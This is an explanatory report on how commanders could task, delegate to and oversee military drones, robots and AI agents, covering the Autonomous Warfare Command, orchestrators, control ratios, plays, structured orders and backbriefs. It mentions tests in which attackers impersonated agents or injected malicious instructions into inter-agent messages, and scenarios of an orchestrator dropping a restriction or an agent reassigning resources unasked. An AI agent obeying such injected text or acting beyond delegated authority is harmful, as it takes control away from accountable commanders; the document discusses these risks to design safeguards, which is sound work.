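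Ground robots in infantry units formally have a simpler place in the chain of command. In the company of 2028 that Jensen and Kwon imagined, the vehicles belong to squads, so a squad leader would normally command them. But some carry mortars, and a company commander will want to mass the fire of all the mortars on one target. The squad leader might then command where the vehicle goes while the company commander controls when it fires. Their orders will conflict whenever the squad has to move during a fire mission. The company can set a rule beforehand, for example that the vehicle finishes firing unless the squad leader reports that it is in danger.

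Hepworth and colleagues expect that individual soldiers may increasingly control or even command robots, particularly in places too dangerous for people. A private could then direct more firepower than his sergeant. His rank gives him no authority over the robots, so that authority would have to come from the sergeant's order.

Agent Network, the US system whose agents present options to commanders, does the work of a staff and is not part of a squad or formation. Tucker (2026), in *Agentic-AI tool aims to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’*, reports that the system is meant to work this quickly and that concerns continue about the power and governance of software agents.

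Even when an agent gives no orders, it can be unclear whose orders it follows. If two commanders use the same agents, one may be looking for missile launchers and the other for safe supply routes, and somebody's priorities will determine what the agents search for first. A named officer should be responsible for those priorities, and every commander who receives the options should be able to see them. This is more pressing when decisions are fast, because a commander with thirty seconds to choose among four options has little time to ask what else the agents might have offered. Richard and colleagues warn against assuming human oversight just because an operator is present.

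| Arrangement | Immediate commander | Who else has a claim on it | Who could take over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncrewed jet with a fighter | Pilot | Battle manager | Battle manager, or another pilot |
| Uncrewed jet under a command centre | Battle manager | Pilots who need its support | Another controller, or a pilot nearby |
| Mortar vehicle in a squad | Squad leader | Captain, for its fire | The next soldier in the squad's succession |
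| Agents that present options | The officer who owns their priorities | Other commanders who use them | That officer's deputy or relief |

The last column is a reasonable design rather than published policy.

### What the Autonomous Warfare Command will command

In the United States, the Army, Navy and other services recruit, train and equip forces, while combatant commands direct operations. Inside Government Contracts' *The Pentagon's New Sub-Unified Command for Autonomous Warfare* (2026) counts eleven combatant commands. Some are geographic, like Indo-Pacific Command, and others are functional, like Transportation Command.

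In April 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, told Congress that autonomous warfare would get a sub-unified command, which DefenseScoop (2026) defines as a joint organisation under an existing combatant command. By 30 September the plan had grown into an Autonomous Warfare Command, which, according to *Hegseth Unveils Six Major Initiatives at Quantico Speech* (2026), is to be a functional combatant command under a four-star officer by 1 October 2027. Peniston (2026), in *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’*, counts it as the twelfth combatant command.

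As of December 2026, the new U.S. Autonomous Warfare Command has no forces under it. Vincent (2026) reports in *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command* that the department still has to obtain legislation from Congress. Until then, a team called Project Agincourt is to prototype a way of buying equipment that links operators with entrepreneurs and moves decisions and money closer to front-line units. Each military department is also phasing in career specialties for people who work with autonomous systems.

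The announcements are much clearer about what the command will supply than about whom it will lead in combat. The Reuters report carried in Slashdot's *Pentagon Creates 'Autowarcom' to Expand AI and Drone Capabilities* (2026) describes the command as "building and providing" autonomous and robotic capabilities for the whole military. Vincent reports that it will have "service-like authorities" and quotes Hegseth's promise to "fuse procurement with operations at scale", which suggests a role beyond supply. The nearest precedent is probably US Special Operations Command, which trains its forces and buys some of their equipment, while regional commanders usually direct those forces once they deploy. On that model, the Autonomous Warfare Command might supply the lieutenant's drone, but she would still take her orders from the captain.

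Another organisation, the Southcom Autonomous Warfare Command, has almost the same name but a different job. The general in charge of U.S. Southern Command, which covers Central and South America and the Caribbean, set it up. According to Seapower's *Southcom Establishes Autonomous Warfare Command*, it will use uncrewed systems. Its place in the operational chain is clear because it is part of a regional commander's force.

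Myers and Tucker (2026) report in *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command* that each service will add a further layer by setting up a component command. Scanlon reports that the Army's vice chief of staff has been tasked with its new Futures and Autonomous Systems Command.

The boundary between supplying and commanding is less firm for machines than for rifles, because a supplier's software update can change how a drone behaves in the middle of somebody else's operation. The lieutenant's commander should therefore be able to delay an update, and the lieutenant should at least hear about it before it is installed.

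### Machines under machines

An orchestrator is a machine in the middle of the chain, between a staff officer and the subagents. The safest rule is that it can pass on only authority it has. If the officer has allowed it to read supply records but not to move supplies, no subagent should be able to move them either.

*A Proposal for an Agentic AI Architecture to Support Multi-Domain Decision-Making* (Braga, Barbieri and colleagues, 2026) describes such a system for the Brazilian armed forces. An orchestrator divides each request among specialised agents, which can access only the tools and data their roles require. Permissions also depend on the type of work. An agent doing administrative work may search non-sensitive logistics data fairly freely. One at theatre level may propose courses of action for the operational commander to approve, and one attached to a single ship or unit may only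 raise alerts and make suggestions. A human must approve any recommendation that would affect operational or weapon systems. The system logs every instruction and must be able to trace each one to an authenticated source in the chain of command.

This design exists only on paper, and Braga and colleagues propose to test it in a simulated exercise. They want to measure how often people override it and how long approval takes. These are good measures, because a gate that approves everything in two seconds provides little oversight. They also cite tests in which attackers impersonated agents or inserted malicious instructions into the material agents exchanged. Without adequate safeguards, up to 100% of the attacks succeeded. A subagent that obeys any message in the orchestrator's format would also obey an impostor who used that format.

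Even honest subagents can produce a bad plan together. Richard and colleagues point out that outputs which are valid separately may conflict when an orchestrator combines them. For example, one subagent might send fuel trucks over a ford at nine while another schedules a strike on the road beyond it for the same time. It can be hard to establish afterwards which component caused the failure. Subagents can also join after the system has passed its tests, so the officer in charge may not know how many there are. An up-to-date list of subagents, with the authority of each, would help with both problems.

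The machine's place in the middle of the chain of command is harder to define in a coalition. Richard and colleagues outline an operation in which several countries bring their own decision-support systems, each with national rules of engagement and secrecy rules. A single coalition orchestrator sits above these systems, treats each one as a subagent and combines their answers, but the decisions still go out through the separate national chains of command.

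Suppose one country's rules forbid strikes near a dam. Its system sends the orchestrator a summary of those rules in ordinary English, and the orchestrator leaves out the restriction when it shortens the summary. The joint plan then assigns that country's aircraft to strike the dam. That country's officers may catch the mistake, but by then the other countries have planned around the strike.

Richard and colleagues use an older framework, by David Alberts and Richard Hayes, to describe what has changed. It characterises any command system by who decides what, who communicates with whom, and who knows what. Adding agents can change all three at once. In a coalition, officers who used to phone their counterparts may now get a combined summary, and the country that runs the orchestrator gains influence over what everyone else considers. This can happen without any change to treaties or orders.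 Allies could address the risk with little effort by agreeing that the orchestrator sends national systems requests and never orders, that a national officer accepts each one, and that national restrictions are sent as fixed data fields that no agent may summarise.

### Machines above people

In *Minotaurs, Not Centaurs* (2023), the philosopher Robert Sparrow and Adam Henschke argue that machines may end up directing soldiers. Writers on military AI often describe the ideal team as a centaur, with a human head on a machine's body. Sparrow and Henschke expect many teams to look more like the minotaur, which had a bull's head on a man's body. Computers are getting good at planning and allocating, while robots still have trouble with stairs, rubble and doors. A force that assigned each job to whoever did it best could therefore have software choose the routes that soldiers walk.

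A machine can reach this position without anyone appointing it. In another of Richard and colleagues' scenarios, an agent translates strategic direction into guidance for lower headquarters. As the campaign develops, it adjusts priorities and resource assignments without waiting for each level to ask. If it reassigns a captain's fuel trucks to another company, the captain has in effect received an order. He needs to know which human authorised it and whom he can call to object.

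In *Artificial Intelligence and US Military Cadets' Attitudes about Future War* (2024), Sparrow and Paul Lushenko, a US Army officer, studied what future officers think. Their views matter because they will be the lieutenants who work with these machines. But attitudes are weak evidence about behaviour. Only a realistic exercise could begin to show whether a soldier would cross open ground because a machine told him to.

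Nichols (2026), in *Stop Using AI. Start Commanding It*, mentions a British officer who suggested promoting a robot to corporal and putting humans under its command. The idea has some practical appeal. Strangers can see immediately from rank who should defer to whom, and rank determines who takes over when a leader is killed or incapacitated. If an unfamiliar robotic supply vehicle had a rank, a private would know whether its message "unload the ammunition first" was an instruction or a suggestion.

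Rank also carries accountability, which a machine cannot bear. Nichols wants commanders to treat agents as subordinates, but observes that a person ordered into a position becomes answerable and an agent does not, so the human commander has to own every authority and risk. The U.S. Army's view that command belongs by law to an individual supports the same conclusion.

Rank also implies broad competence. People expect a corporal who can lead a night patrol to be able to read a map. Nichols cites tests by the nonprofit Model Evaluation and Threat Research which show that this assumption fits AI poorly. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed a 30-hour robotics task in all six attempts, but failed twice on a ten-second task that a model three years older had solved. Nichols recommends qualifying agents task by task.

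A written delegation would provide most of the benefit of giving a machine rank, without the rank itself. The platoon sergeant could state that, until six o'clock, the autonomous supply vehicle decides on his authority where trucks park and in what order soldiers unload them. A soldier who disagrees with one of its decisions takes it up with the sergeant. If the sergeant is killed, his successor decides whether the delegation continues, and the vehicle never moves up the chain of command.

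### How many machines one person can direct

Armies keep the span of control small. A US rifle platoon has three rifle squads and a weapons squad, so the lieutenant directs about thirty people through a few leaders. Researchers on human-robot interaction, including Dan Olsen and Michael Goodrich, use a similar measure for machines, called fan-out. It depends on neglect time, which is how long a machine can work unattended before its performance drops below an acceptable level, and interaction time, which is how long a person needs to get it working properly again.

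Fan-out = neglect time / interaction time + 1

If a drone has a neglect time of 240 seconds and an interaction time of 30 seconds, its operator can give 30 seconds each to eight other drones while it works alone. The fan-out is 240 / 30 + 1, or nine.

Nine drones is an upper limit, which assumes that the operator never pauses and notices at once when a drone needs help. Mary Cummings and colleagues added waiting time to the calculation. If each drone waits 30 seconds while the operator notices it and works out what it has been doing, every visit takes a minute, and the fan-out drops to 240 / (30 + 30) + 1, or five. This adjustment lowers the fan-out too much if the operator is usefully helping another drone during the wait, although the waiting drone is still doing its job badly or not at all.

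The lieutenant cannot manage five drones because she also has a platoon to lead. Each drone needs 60 seconds of attention in every 300, a fifth of one person's time, so if she can spare half of hers, she can direct two. These figures will change in combat. If the drones then need help after 60 seconds instead of 240, the fan-out falls to two even for a full-time operator, and all the drones need the extra attention at once. A unit should decide how many drones to assign each operator from neglect times, the periods a drone can work unattended, measured under pressure.

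One person supervised about a hundred vehicles in OFFSET, a DARPA programme that tested swarms of small aircraft and ground robots at US Army urban training sites. Julie Adams, Joshua Hamell and Phillip Walker reported on the final exercise in *Can a Single Human Supervise a Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* (2023). They estimated the swarm commander's workload with an algorithm that combines five components. The estimates often exceeded the overload threshold, but the commander still completed the missions.

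At 30 seconds per vehicle and with no waiting, a fan-out of a hundred would require each vehicle to manage alone for nearly 50 minutes. The swarm commander instead gave tasks to groups, such as surrounding a building, and the software divided the work among the vehicles. If one 30-second order directs twenty vehicles, a hundred vehicles make only five groups, the same number that the formula gave for single drones with a wait. OFFSET is therefore consistent with the fan-out formula, but it shows that the formula should count the separate tasks that need attention.

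The trials are good evidence that group tasking works outside a simulator, but weaker evidence that it would work in a platoon. The team was reporting on its own system, the swarm commander had no soldiers to lead, and an exercise has no real casualties and no enemy with a strong incentive to break the link. A wrong order also does more harm when it moves twenty vehicles instead of one.

Combat use has so far involved much smaller numbers. The Wall Street Journal reported in September 2025 that a Ukrainian unit using swarming software from the company Swarmer usually sent out three drones at a time, with a crew of three people to plan, operate and navigate. Software that lets one person supervise a hundred vehicles on a training site may therefore save far fewer people at first than that ratio suggests. A commander who is counting on the savings should keep enough trained operators to take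 over a group when the supervisor is overloaded.

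## Giving the machine a task

In the DARPA swarm exercise, one order could move a whole group of vehicles because the software filled in the details. Every order leaves something for the machine to work out, and the form of the order largely determines how much.

A commander can steer the machine with direct commands, call a named "play" and set a few parameters, fill in a structured digital order, or explain in ordinary language what she wants and why. Suppose the lieutenant at the ford wants her drone to look for vehicles on the road from the east between 6:00 and 6:30.

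| Form | The order | What the machine has to work out |
|---|---|---|
| Direct commands | Take off at 05:55 and climb to 100 metres. Fly to point A, then point B. Circle B with the camera on the junction. Fly home at 06:30. | How to hold its course and height |
| Named play | Route reconnaissance. Route: east road, junction to ford. Aircraft: drone 1. Time: 06:00 to 06:30. Keep out: far bank. | The flight path and where to point the camera |
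| Structured digital order | Who: drone 1, for the platoon leader. What: reconnoitre. Where: east road, junction to ford. When: 06:00 to 06:30. Why: to enable the battalion's crossing. | The same, and which of its programs fits "reconnoitre" |
| Intent in ordinary language | "The battalion has to be over the ford by noon. From six to half past, give me enough warning of anything coming from the east to clear the crossing. Stay on our side of the river." | The same, and where to look, what counts as a threat and how much warning is enough |

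Direct commands give the most predictable results but take the most attention. They suit a machine whose abilities the commander doubts, or an operation with tight timing. But soldiers may rely on them for too long. Breaking Defense's *Let Your Robots Off The Leash* reports that in experiments by DARPA and the Army, soldiers tried to micromanage their drones and ground robots, which slowed reactions and restricted tactics.

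### Calling a play

A coach can call a play in two words because the players have practised it. Christopher Miller and his colleagues built a family of control systems called Playbook on this idea. Miller's *Delegation Architectures* describes a version for planning missions for uncrewed combat aircraft. The operator selects a play such as "Airfield Denial" and must supply a target, a home base, a staging point and a rendezvous point. The operator can then press "Finish Plan" and leave the rest to the planning software, or go down a level and specify details such as whether the aircraft approach in formation. As few as five selections produce a workable plan for several aircraft. If the target is too far away for the fuel on board, the planner reports that it cannot make the plan work.

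This depends on the operator and the software breaking the job down in the same way. In the stored model, an airfield denial mission consists of an approach, an attack and a withdrawal, and the approach includes taking off. A trained pilot would assume the same. *Designing flexible interaction between humans and automation*, which Miller wrote with the psychologist Raja Parasuraman in 2007, argues that a supervisor and subordinate need a shared model of tasks and subtasks before the supervisor can delegate.

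Miller distinguishes five things a supervisor can hand over, each of which gives the subordinate a different duty:

- A goal: bring about a certain state of affairs, by any means available.
- A plan: carry out these steps, whatever the outcome.
- A prohibition: avoid these actions or states.
- A requirement: include these actions or states in whatever you do.
- A policy: choose between options according to this statement of how good or bad various outcomes are.

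If a lieutenant gives a drone waypoints around a road junction, she has given it a plan. When fog covers the junction, the drone follows the plan and circles in the fog for half an hour. If she instead gives it the goal of spotting vehicles there, it has to find a better position or report that it can't. A person would probably treat the waypoints as a means to the goal without being told, so an officer used to human subordinates may not notice whether she has given a plan or a goal.

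The evidence that plays help is encouraging but limited. *A Flexible Delegation-Type Interface Enhances System Performance in Human Supervision* (2005) describes three experiments in which people supervised up to eight simulated robots in a game of capture the flag, using plays, waypoints or both. In *Adaptive Delegation Interfaces (ADI) for Improved Situation Awareness* (2007), Freedy, Weltman, Parasuraman and colleagues judged that this work had "partially validated" the idea for a relatively simple task.

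*Multi-Operator Multi-UAV (MOMU) Control* (Fern, Draper and colleagues, 2018) describes a later experiment that came closer to military work. Six pairs of young men shared three or five simulated drones. One man in each pair watched a building entrance in a city, and the other watched a suburban road. They had to mark civilian vehicles, track military ones, fire on any that acquired a gun, and answer chat messages. They did this by hand, with a set of camera aids, or with three plays: watch a point, reconnoitre a route, and prepare to fire on a target.

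Plays clearly helped with some tasks. In the city, operators took about 33 seconds to fire on a target with plays and 65 seconds by hand. They correctly marked 66% of civilian vehicles with plays and 58% by hand. But they answered only 55% of chat messages with plays, compared with 64% by hand, and their workload ratings did not differ significantly. On a score combining all the tasks, operators earned 0.662 of the possible points with plays and 0.616 by hand, a difference too small to rule out chance. Fern and colleagues' conclusion that Playbook performed better overall is slightly stronger than these scores justify.

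The camera aids lowered the combined score to 0.475, although the participants rated them as useful as the plays, at 6.75 out of 7. A unit choosing a control system should therefore not rely on its operators' preferences. All the participants regularly played video games and had no military experience, and the three plays fitted the three main jobs almost perfectly. An operator in the field will sometimes need something that no play covers. He then has to go back to waypoints, perhaps after months without practice, or use a play that nearly fits.

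No form of delegation is likely to be best in every situation. *How different delegation forms can preserve control in Human Machine Teams* (2023), a master's-level study from Radboud University in the Netherlands, compared three forms of delegation: plays, single tasks and goals. Participants cooked in a simulated kitchen with an AI teammate whose abilities were deliberately impaired to different degrees. Each form had different strengths and weaknesses. Cooking is very different from a military operation such as a river crossing, but the result supports Miller's view that a supervisor should be able to move between levels of detail.

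### Structured digital orders

A play is specific to the system that stores it. An army with equipment from many makers also needs a form of order that all of it can read. The most developed one comes from military simulation. When a headquarters trained against a computer simulation, people traditionally had to type its orders into the simulator. Around 2000, researchers working with the U.S. Army began developing Battle Management Language, a restricted vocabulary and grammar for orders and reports, to remove this step.

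The language is built around who, what, when, where and why. Ulrich Schade and Michael Hieb devised a grammar for it in which an order starts with a verb, followed by the unit giving the order, the unit receiving it, whatever the action affects, the place, the start and end times, the reason, and a label that lets other orders refer to it. The verbs come from a fixed list with agreed definitions, so that every system interprets "reconnoitre" the same way, which may not be true of a phrase like "have a look at the road".

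The Simulation Interoperability Standards Organization published a version of Battle Management Language for coalitions in 2014. Its 2020 successor, C2SIM, combines orders and reports with a description of the starting situation, such as which units exist and where they are. C2SIM is meant to link command systems to simulations, but a real vehicle needs much the same information as a simulated one. Researchers have also used Battle Management Language to command groups of robots.

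Software can check a structured order before anyone sends it. It can reject an end time that falls before the start time, a place that is not on the map, or a sender without authority over the drone. The same fields give an investigator a clear record of what the commander ordered. However, the commander can only give orders that the vocabulary can express. If the lieutenant wants the drone to "make them think we're crossing further north", the vocabulary may have no verb for that.

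The "why" field helps a machine only if its software can act on the reason given. In the lieutenant's order, the field might contain "enable" and the label of the battalion's crossing order. A sergeant who reads this will work out that the drone should leave the road if a threat to the crossing appears elsewhere. The drone will do so only if its software can look up the crossing, work out what would endanger it, and change the task. Otherwise, the drone stores the reason but behaves the same as it would without it. A buyer who is told that a system "accepts commander's intent" should ask what the system does differently when only the reason changes.

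### Loading the key tasks before launch

A drone that has lost its link to jamming cannot receive a better order. In an essay for West Point's Modern War Institute, Matthew Corbett, an Army intelligence officer, proposes that units load part of the commander's intent into a drone before takeoff. He chooses the key tasks, which Army doctrine defines as "significant activities the force must perform" to reach the desired end state. These tasks are specific enough to turn into instructions for a machine.

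In his fictional case, a ground unit has to find enemy systems and pass their locations to the artillery. The unit has ranked the systems by importance and marked the areas where it expects them. Jamming cuts off its drones soon after launch, so they follow their stored tasks. Each drone flies to the marked areas in sequence. If the enemy is also jamming GPS, it navigates with its motion sensors and by mapping its surroundings. Image-recognition software compares the camera picture with the list. When it finds a match, the drone estimates the target's grid coordinates, then flies back towards where it lost the link. Once it reconnects, it sends the coordinates, and the operator gives it the same intent or a new one.

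The proposal is attractive because the drone needs only a list of places, a list of objects and a rule for coming back, and does not have to understand a battle. Corbett writes that the necessary techniques exist separately, although no single military system yet combines them.

It leaves out the purpose of the operation. Suppose a drone finds the third system on the list in the first area it searches. It could return with the coordinates or carry on to the next area, where the most important system may be. The drone should return if the unit needs to protect a river crossing in twenty minutes, but keep looking if the unit is counting launchers for an attack the next day. The key tasks are the same in both situations. Corbett also wants to load the end state, but the drones in his example never use it to choose between tasks.

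The unit could write a rule for this particular choice, for example that the drone should return after the first find or after fifteen minutes. But someone has to think of the choice beforehand, and commanders give subordinates a purpose because they know they cannot foresee every choice. Preloaded tasks are therefore more like a good contingency plan than a full version of the commander's intent, though that may well be enough for a cheap reconnaissance drone.

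### Orders in plain speech

A language model could let the commander give orders without the menus or the fixed vocabulary. In the most cautious design, software turns her speech into text, and the model turns the text into a play or a structured order. Conventional software then checks the result and shows it to her. A separate planner works out the movements, and the model never controls the aircraft.

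In January 2026 the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit, which buys commercial technology for the armed forces, announced up to $100 million in prizes for a system of roughly this kind, an "orchestrator" to direct groups of vehicles. Defense One (2026) reports that the orchestrator should let commanders control different drones from different makers. According to Defense Daily's *DIU, DAWG, Navy Launch $100 Million Challenge For Autonomous System Control*, it has to turn a commander's intent, given by voice, text and touch, into machine actions. Breaking Defense's *DIU offers $100M in prizes for voice-controlled AI-enabled drone swarm ‘orchestrator’* adds that any service member should be able to give the orders without a remote pilot's special training.

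Lieutenant General Frank Donovan, who directs the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, one of the sponsors, wants plain language that expresses "desired effects, constraints, timing, and priorities" (Defense Innovation Unit, *DIU and DAWG Launch Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator Prize Challenge*). His list matches Miller's goals, prohibitions, requirements and policies fairly well. It omits the reason for the operation, but a short public statement is no guide to what the software will eventually accept.

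TechRadar's *The Pentagon wants swarms of voice-controlled AI drones* lists SpaceX and xAI among the entrants in the six-month contest and cautions that true swarming remains largely unproven in combat. DroneDJ (2026) reports that several people familiar with the contest told Bloomberg it would be critical to limit generative AI to translation and keep humans in the loop.

That is a sensible limit, but it is hard to say where translation stops. If the lieutenant says "watch the road from six", the model can fill in the verb, the place and the start time, but she has given no end time. If the model enters 06:30 because most reconnaissance flights last half an hour, it has made a decision for her, and the finished order will look as though she made it. A strict translator would leave the field empty and ask. Designers could also mark every value the commander did not supply, so that she can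 see what the model has added.

Research on the accuracy of such translation in military use has been slow to appear. Corbett writes that general research has shown that software can extract the meaning of a written intent and break it into tasks, but he found little work with a military focus. In COA-GPT, an early example from 2024, Vinicius Goecks and Nicholas Waytowich of the U.S. Army's research laboratory had a language model turn a mission description into plans for a military scenario in the video game *StarCraft II*. They judged the plans by the game's score and the casualties on each side, which show whether a plan wins but not whether it follows the order. For example, sending the drone across the river might find the enemy sooner even though it violates the lieutenant's order.

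An error rate for translation should therefore compare the order the commander gave with the order the machine received, field by field. Small errors add up quickly. Suppose a model gets each field right 98% of the time and an order has eight fields. If the errors are independent, the share of orders that are right throughout is

0.98^8 = 0.85

so about one order in seven contains a mistake. To get 99% of orders entirely right, the model would have to get each field right about 99.9% of the time.

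The kinds of errors a system makes matter as much as the number. Checking software will catch a missing place or an impossible time, but not a plausible mistake, such as the wrong one of two bridges or a "do not" dropped from a long sentence. A test should count omissions, changes and additions separately, and it should use the speech of tired people over bad radios, since those are the conditions the system will work in.

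### Whether mission command can apply to a machine

Two assessments six years apart give different answers on whether the principles of mission command hold for a machine. The question matters because plain speech makes it tempting to command a drone exactly as one would a lieutenant. In *Mission Command and Armed Robotic Systems Command and Control*, Bunker (2020) started from the position that mission command is "solely meant for human-to-human" command and assessed the U.S. Army's seven principles. In 2026 Hepworth and colleagues revised his verdicts on six of them.

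| Principle | Bunker | Hepworth and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Risk acceptance | Yes | Yes |
| Competence | Yes | Left out |
| Mission orders | Yes and no | Yes |
| Commander's intent | Yes and no | Yes |
| Shared understanding | Yes and no | Yes (functional confidence) |
| Disciplined initiative | Yes and no | Yes (functionally bounded) |
| Mutual trust | No | No |

Viher (2020), a Croatian brigadier who reviewed Bunker's paper, argues that machines can be competent and accept risk because algorithms can handle both and neither depends on emotion. Machines can achieve understanding in a logical sense but not a moral one. They can work with intent, orders and initiative when a problem has a clear mathematical definition, but their decisions become much worse than human ones as the situation becomes more complex. Viher rules out trust because it is emotional and grows out of shared experience.

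Hepworth and colleagues base their revision on advances in AI since 2020, a literature review, and their fictional story of the casualty vehicle. The story helps explain what they mean, but it isn't evidence that a machine would behave that way, because they decided how the vehicle behaves. Their four new "yes" answers are best taken as design goals, and some are better supported than others.

Mission orders are the kind of order that machines can most clearly accept. Planning software has worked from such orders at least since Playbook. An operator who selects "Airfield Denial" gives the software something close to a mission order, and the software works out the method.

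The claim that machines can follow a commander's intent is partly right. Engineers can encode an end state, limits and priorities, and a machine can stay within them. It is harder for a machine to use the purpose of a task to replace one that no longer makes sense, which is what commanders need intent for and what disciplined initiative depends on. Hepworth and colleagues say their vehicle solves a problem nobody programmed it for by combining simpler actions it already has. Machines can certainly do this, but the term "functionally bounded" does not explain how anyone would check the bounds in a situation nobody foresaw.

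Shared understanding has the weakest support. Hepworth and colleagues write that a machine can have a functional model of the mission, its limits and the commander's intent. But they acknowledge that researchers measure shared understanding only from the human side, with questionnaires, and that machines' understanding is "neither measured, formalised, nor even defined". It is hard to see how a principle can move from "yes and no" to "yes" without a measure. Their qualification, "functional confidence", does not help much, because it describes the commander's state of mind, and a commander can be confident in a machine that has misunderstood her.

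An examiner could run a narrower test without settling what understanding is, by giving a machine the same task twice with different reasons and then making the original plan unworkable. Suppose the lieutenant orders a drone to watch the road, and fog covers the junction. If she wants to protect the ford, the drone should move back to where it can still see vehicles approaching it. If she wants to know whether the road can carry trucks the next day, the drone should fly on and inspect the surface. A machine that does the same thing both times is not using the reason. A machine that passes many such trials can be said, with some qualification, to use the reason in the situations tested.

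Both assessments may be too generous about risk. Their answer is yes because a machine can calculate the chances of various outcomes and, Hepworth and colleagues add, act on the result. But the Army's principle is about deciding which risks are worth taking. In the fictional case, the commander makes that decision at the start by choosing a route and setting the thresholds. When the vehicle loses contact, it takes a detour that exceeds one of the thresholds, and the commander approves the detour only once it is under way. The vehicle has by then accepted a risk itself, but its choice is sensible only because it is written as having interpreted the commander's intent correctly. The yes for risk therefore depends on the less certain yes for intent.

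Everyone agrees that a commander and a machine cannot trust each other mutually, but they disagree about how much this matters. McCallum's essay for The Forge uses a definition of trust with two parts, a positive expectation of the other party and a willingness to be vulnerable to it. A commander can have both towards a drone, but the drone cannot return them. Hepworth and colleagues think one-way trust may be enough if the machine is reliable and people keep overseeing it.

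*The Principles of Mission Command Applied to Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Michael, 2020), written in the same month as Bunker's work, calls the seven principles "a wise approach for employing lethal autonomous weapons". This seems to contradict Bunker, but Michael was mainly asking how commanders should use such weapons, and he valued the principles because they keep the commander as the final decision-maker. One can agree with him and still doubt that the weapon itself satisfies the principles. Michael also cites Julia Macdonald and Jacquelyn Schneider's survey of people who direct air strikes from the ground. Respondents considered drones riskier and less trustworthy than crewed aircraft, but those with more experience of drones were more likely to prefer them, so one-way trust does seem to grow with use.

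### How an order goes wrong

A machine can follow an order perfectly and still do the wrong thing, often because the commander has assumed something without stating it. The lieutenant who asks for the road to be watched assumes that the drone won't hover where the enemy can see it and guess that a platoon is nearby, which she would never need to tell a scout. Playbook reduces the problem by storing assumptions in the play, but stored assumptions can also be out of date. Miller gives the example of an aircraft already in the air when it receives an airfield denial mission. The play includes taking off, so the software has to detect that this part no longer applies.

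Other orders fail because the machine takes them literally. A drone ordered to report vehicles may send forty messages about farm traffic and none about a hundred soldiers on foot. In Corbett's case, the drone looks for objects that its software labels with the name of an item on the list, so it could accept a burnt-out launcher or a good inflatable decoy as a match. Language models make such errors less likely because they can draw on broad knowledge of what people usually mean, but this lieutenant may sometimes mean something else. A model that reads "vehicles" as "military vehicles" would help her on most days, but it could fail to report enemy soldiers arriving in farm trucks.

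The third common failure is that the commander never ranks her priorities. The lieutenant wants early warning and wants the drone to stay hidden. Flying low gives a better view and makes it easier to spot. Miller's policies address this by attaching a value to each outcome, so that software can compare the options. Suppose warning of a vehicle is worth 10 points and being seen costs 4. If a low flight has a 90% chance of detecting the vehicle and a 70% chance of being seen, and a high flight has chances of 60% and 10%, then

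low: 0.9 × 10 − 0.7 × 4 = 6.2

high: 0.6 × 10 − 0.1 × 4 = 5.6

The drone flies low when the penalty for being seen is 4 points. If the penalty is 6, the low flight scores 4.8 and the high flight scores 5.4, so the drone flies high. The lieutenant may not have known that her choice between 4 and 6 would determine how high the drone flew.

A commander who gives a machine a scoring table can commit herself to a rule she would never say aloud. In the experiment by Fern and colleagues, operators earned 50 points for firing on a correct target and lost 100 for firing on a wrong one. If holding fire scores nothing, a machine that only maximized its expected score would fire whenever it was more than two-thirds sure the target was correct. The points were reasonable for scoring a game, and the researchers never proposed them as a rule for weapons. But a table like this in a real system would set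 a threshold for killing people, whether or not anyone had discussed one.

Visser (2026) argues in *Autonomy and the Future of Australian Air Power* that deciding what matters most must remain a human judgment because it depends on context, including politics and personalities. The commander can express that judgment in words, which are easier to check than points. She might tell the drone to stay hidden unless it sees armoured vehicles, and then to keep them in view even if their crews spot it. She can also ask for a backbrief, in which the machine restates the task before it starts, and check especially for choices it has made on her behalf.

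## Accepting, questioning and refusing an order

After receiving an order, a machine subordinate should run several checks before restating it in a backbrief. If a check fails, the commander needs to know which one. For example, the lieutenant's drone should run these checks if the platoon sergeant tells it to leave the east road and watch a farm track until seven.

| Step | What the drone checks | A possible reply if the check fails |
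|---|---|---|
| Receipt | Did the whole message arrive? | "Say again all after 'farm track'." |
| Authority | May this sender give it tasks? | "I have passed your request to the lieutenant." |
| Ability and resources | Can it see the track, and will its battery last? | "I can stay until 06:40." |
| Other orders | Is anyone relying on it to do something else? | "This leaves the east road unwatched. Which comes first?" |
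| Lawfulness | Would the task break the law of war or the rules of engagement? | "I have not started. I need a decision from the lieutenant." |

If every check passes, the drone gives its backbrief and starts once the sergeant confirms it. If a check fails, the drone should usually ask a question or offer to carry out part of the order, and it should rarely refuse outright.

The drone should check the sender's authority against the list of people who may task it before it checks whether it is able to do the task. Otherwise, it might reveal information such as its remaining battery life to an enemy. The lawfulness check comes last because it depends on the details of the task. The drone also has to repeat this check just before any harmful act, since people may have entered the area in the meantime.

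### "Received" does not mean "will comply"

In military radio procedure, "Roger" means only that the operator has received the last message, while "Wilco" means that he has received it, understands it and will comply. Machine interfaces often blur this distinction. A green tick beside an order on a tablet might mean that the radio delivered the message, that the machine's software could read it, or that its planning software has found a way to do the task. If a lieutenant orders a machine to guard a road and mistakes a confirmation of delivery for a confirmation that it can do the task, he may leave the road unguarded.

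In *Sorry, I Can't Do That*, Briggs and Scheutz (2015) draw on research on conversation to separate the stages of responding to a request. A listener has to pay attention, hear the words, work out their literal meaning and then work out what the speaker wants. Acceptance is a further stage, because a listener who understands the request may still decline it. Everyday replies tend to hide which stage the listener has reached. Briggs and Scheutz's *Strategies and Mechanisms to Enable Dialogue Agents to Respond* lists several ways to accept the request "Can you get me a coffee?", including "Okay" and "Yes, I can." If a lieutenant asks a drone whether it can watch the road, "Yes, I can" might be a promise to do it or only a report that it is able to. A military machine should have one fixed phrase for accepting a task and use it for nothing else.

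A backbrief can catch mistakes that a receipt cannot. Suppose that at 0530 local time the lieutenant tells the drone, "Watch the junction from six." The drone replies, "Received," and then, "I will be over the junction at 0600 Zulu, which is 0800 local." Zulu is the military name for Coordinated Universal Time, which headquarters often use in orders. The lieutenant answers, "Wrong. Six local." The drone then replies, "Over the junction at 0600 local, thirty minutes from now. I take off in twenty-five minutes." It sends "Will comply" only after she says "Correct."

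If the drone had just repeated "junction from six", she would have confirmed it, and the junction would have gone unwatched for two hours. A backbrief should therefore restate the order in different, more concrete terms, including clock times, grid references and the machine's first action.

The backbrief should also come from the plan that the machine is about to carry out. A language model can write a fluent backbrief from the lieutenant's sentence even when the planner has stored a different time or place. If the software builds the backbrief from the order stored in the planner, the lieutenant is checking what the drone will do.

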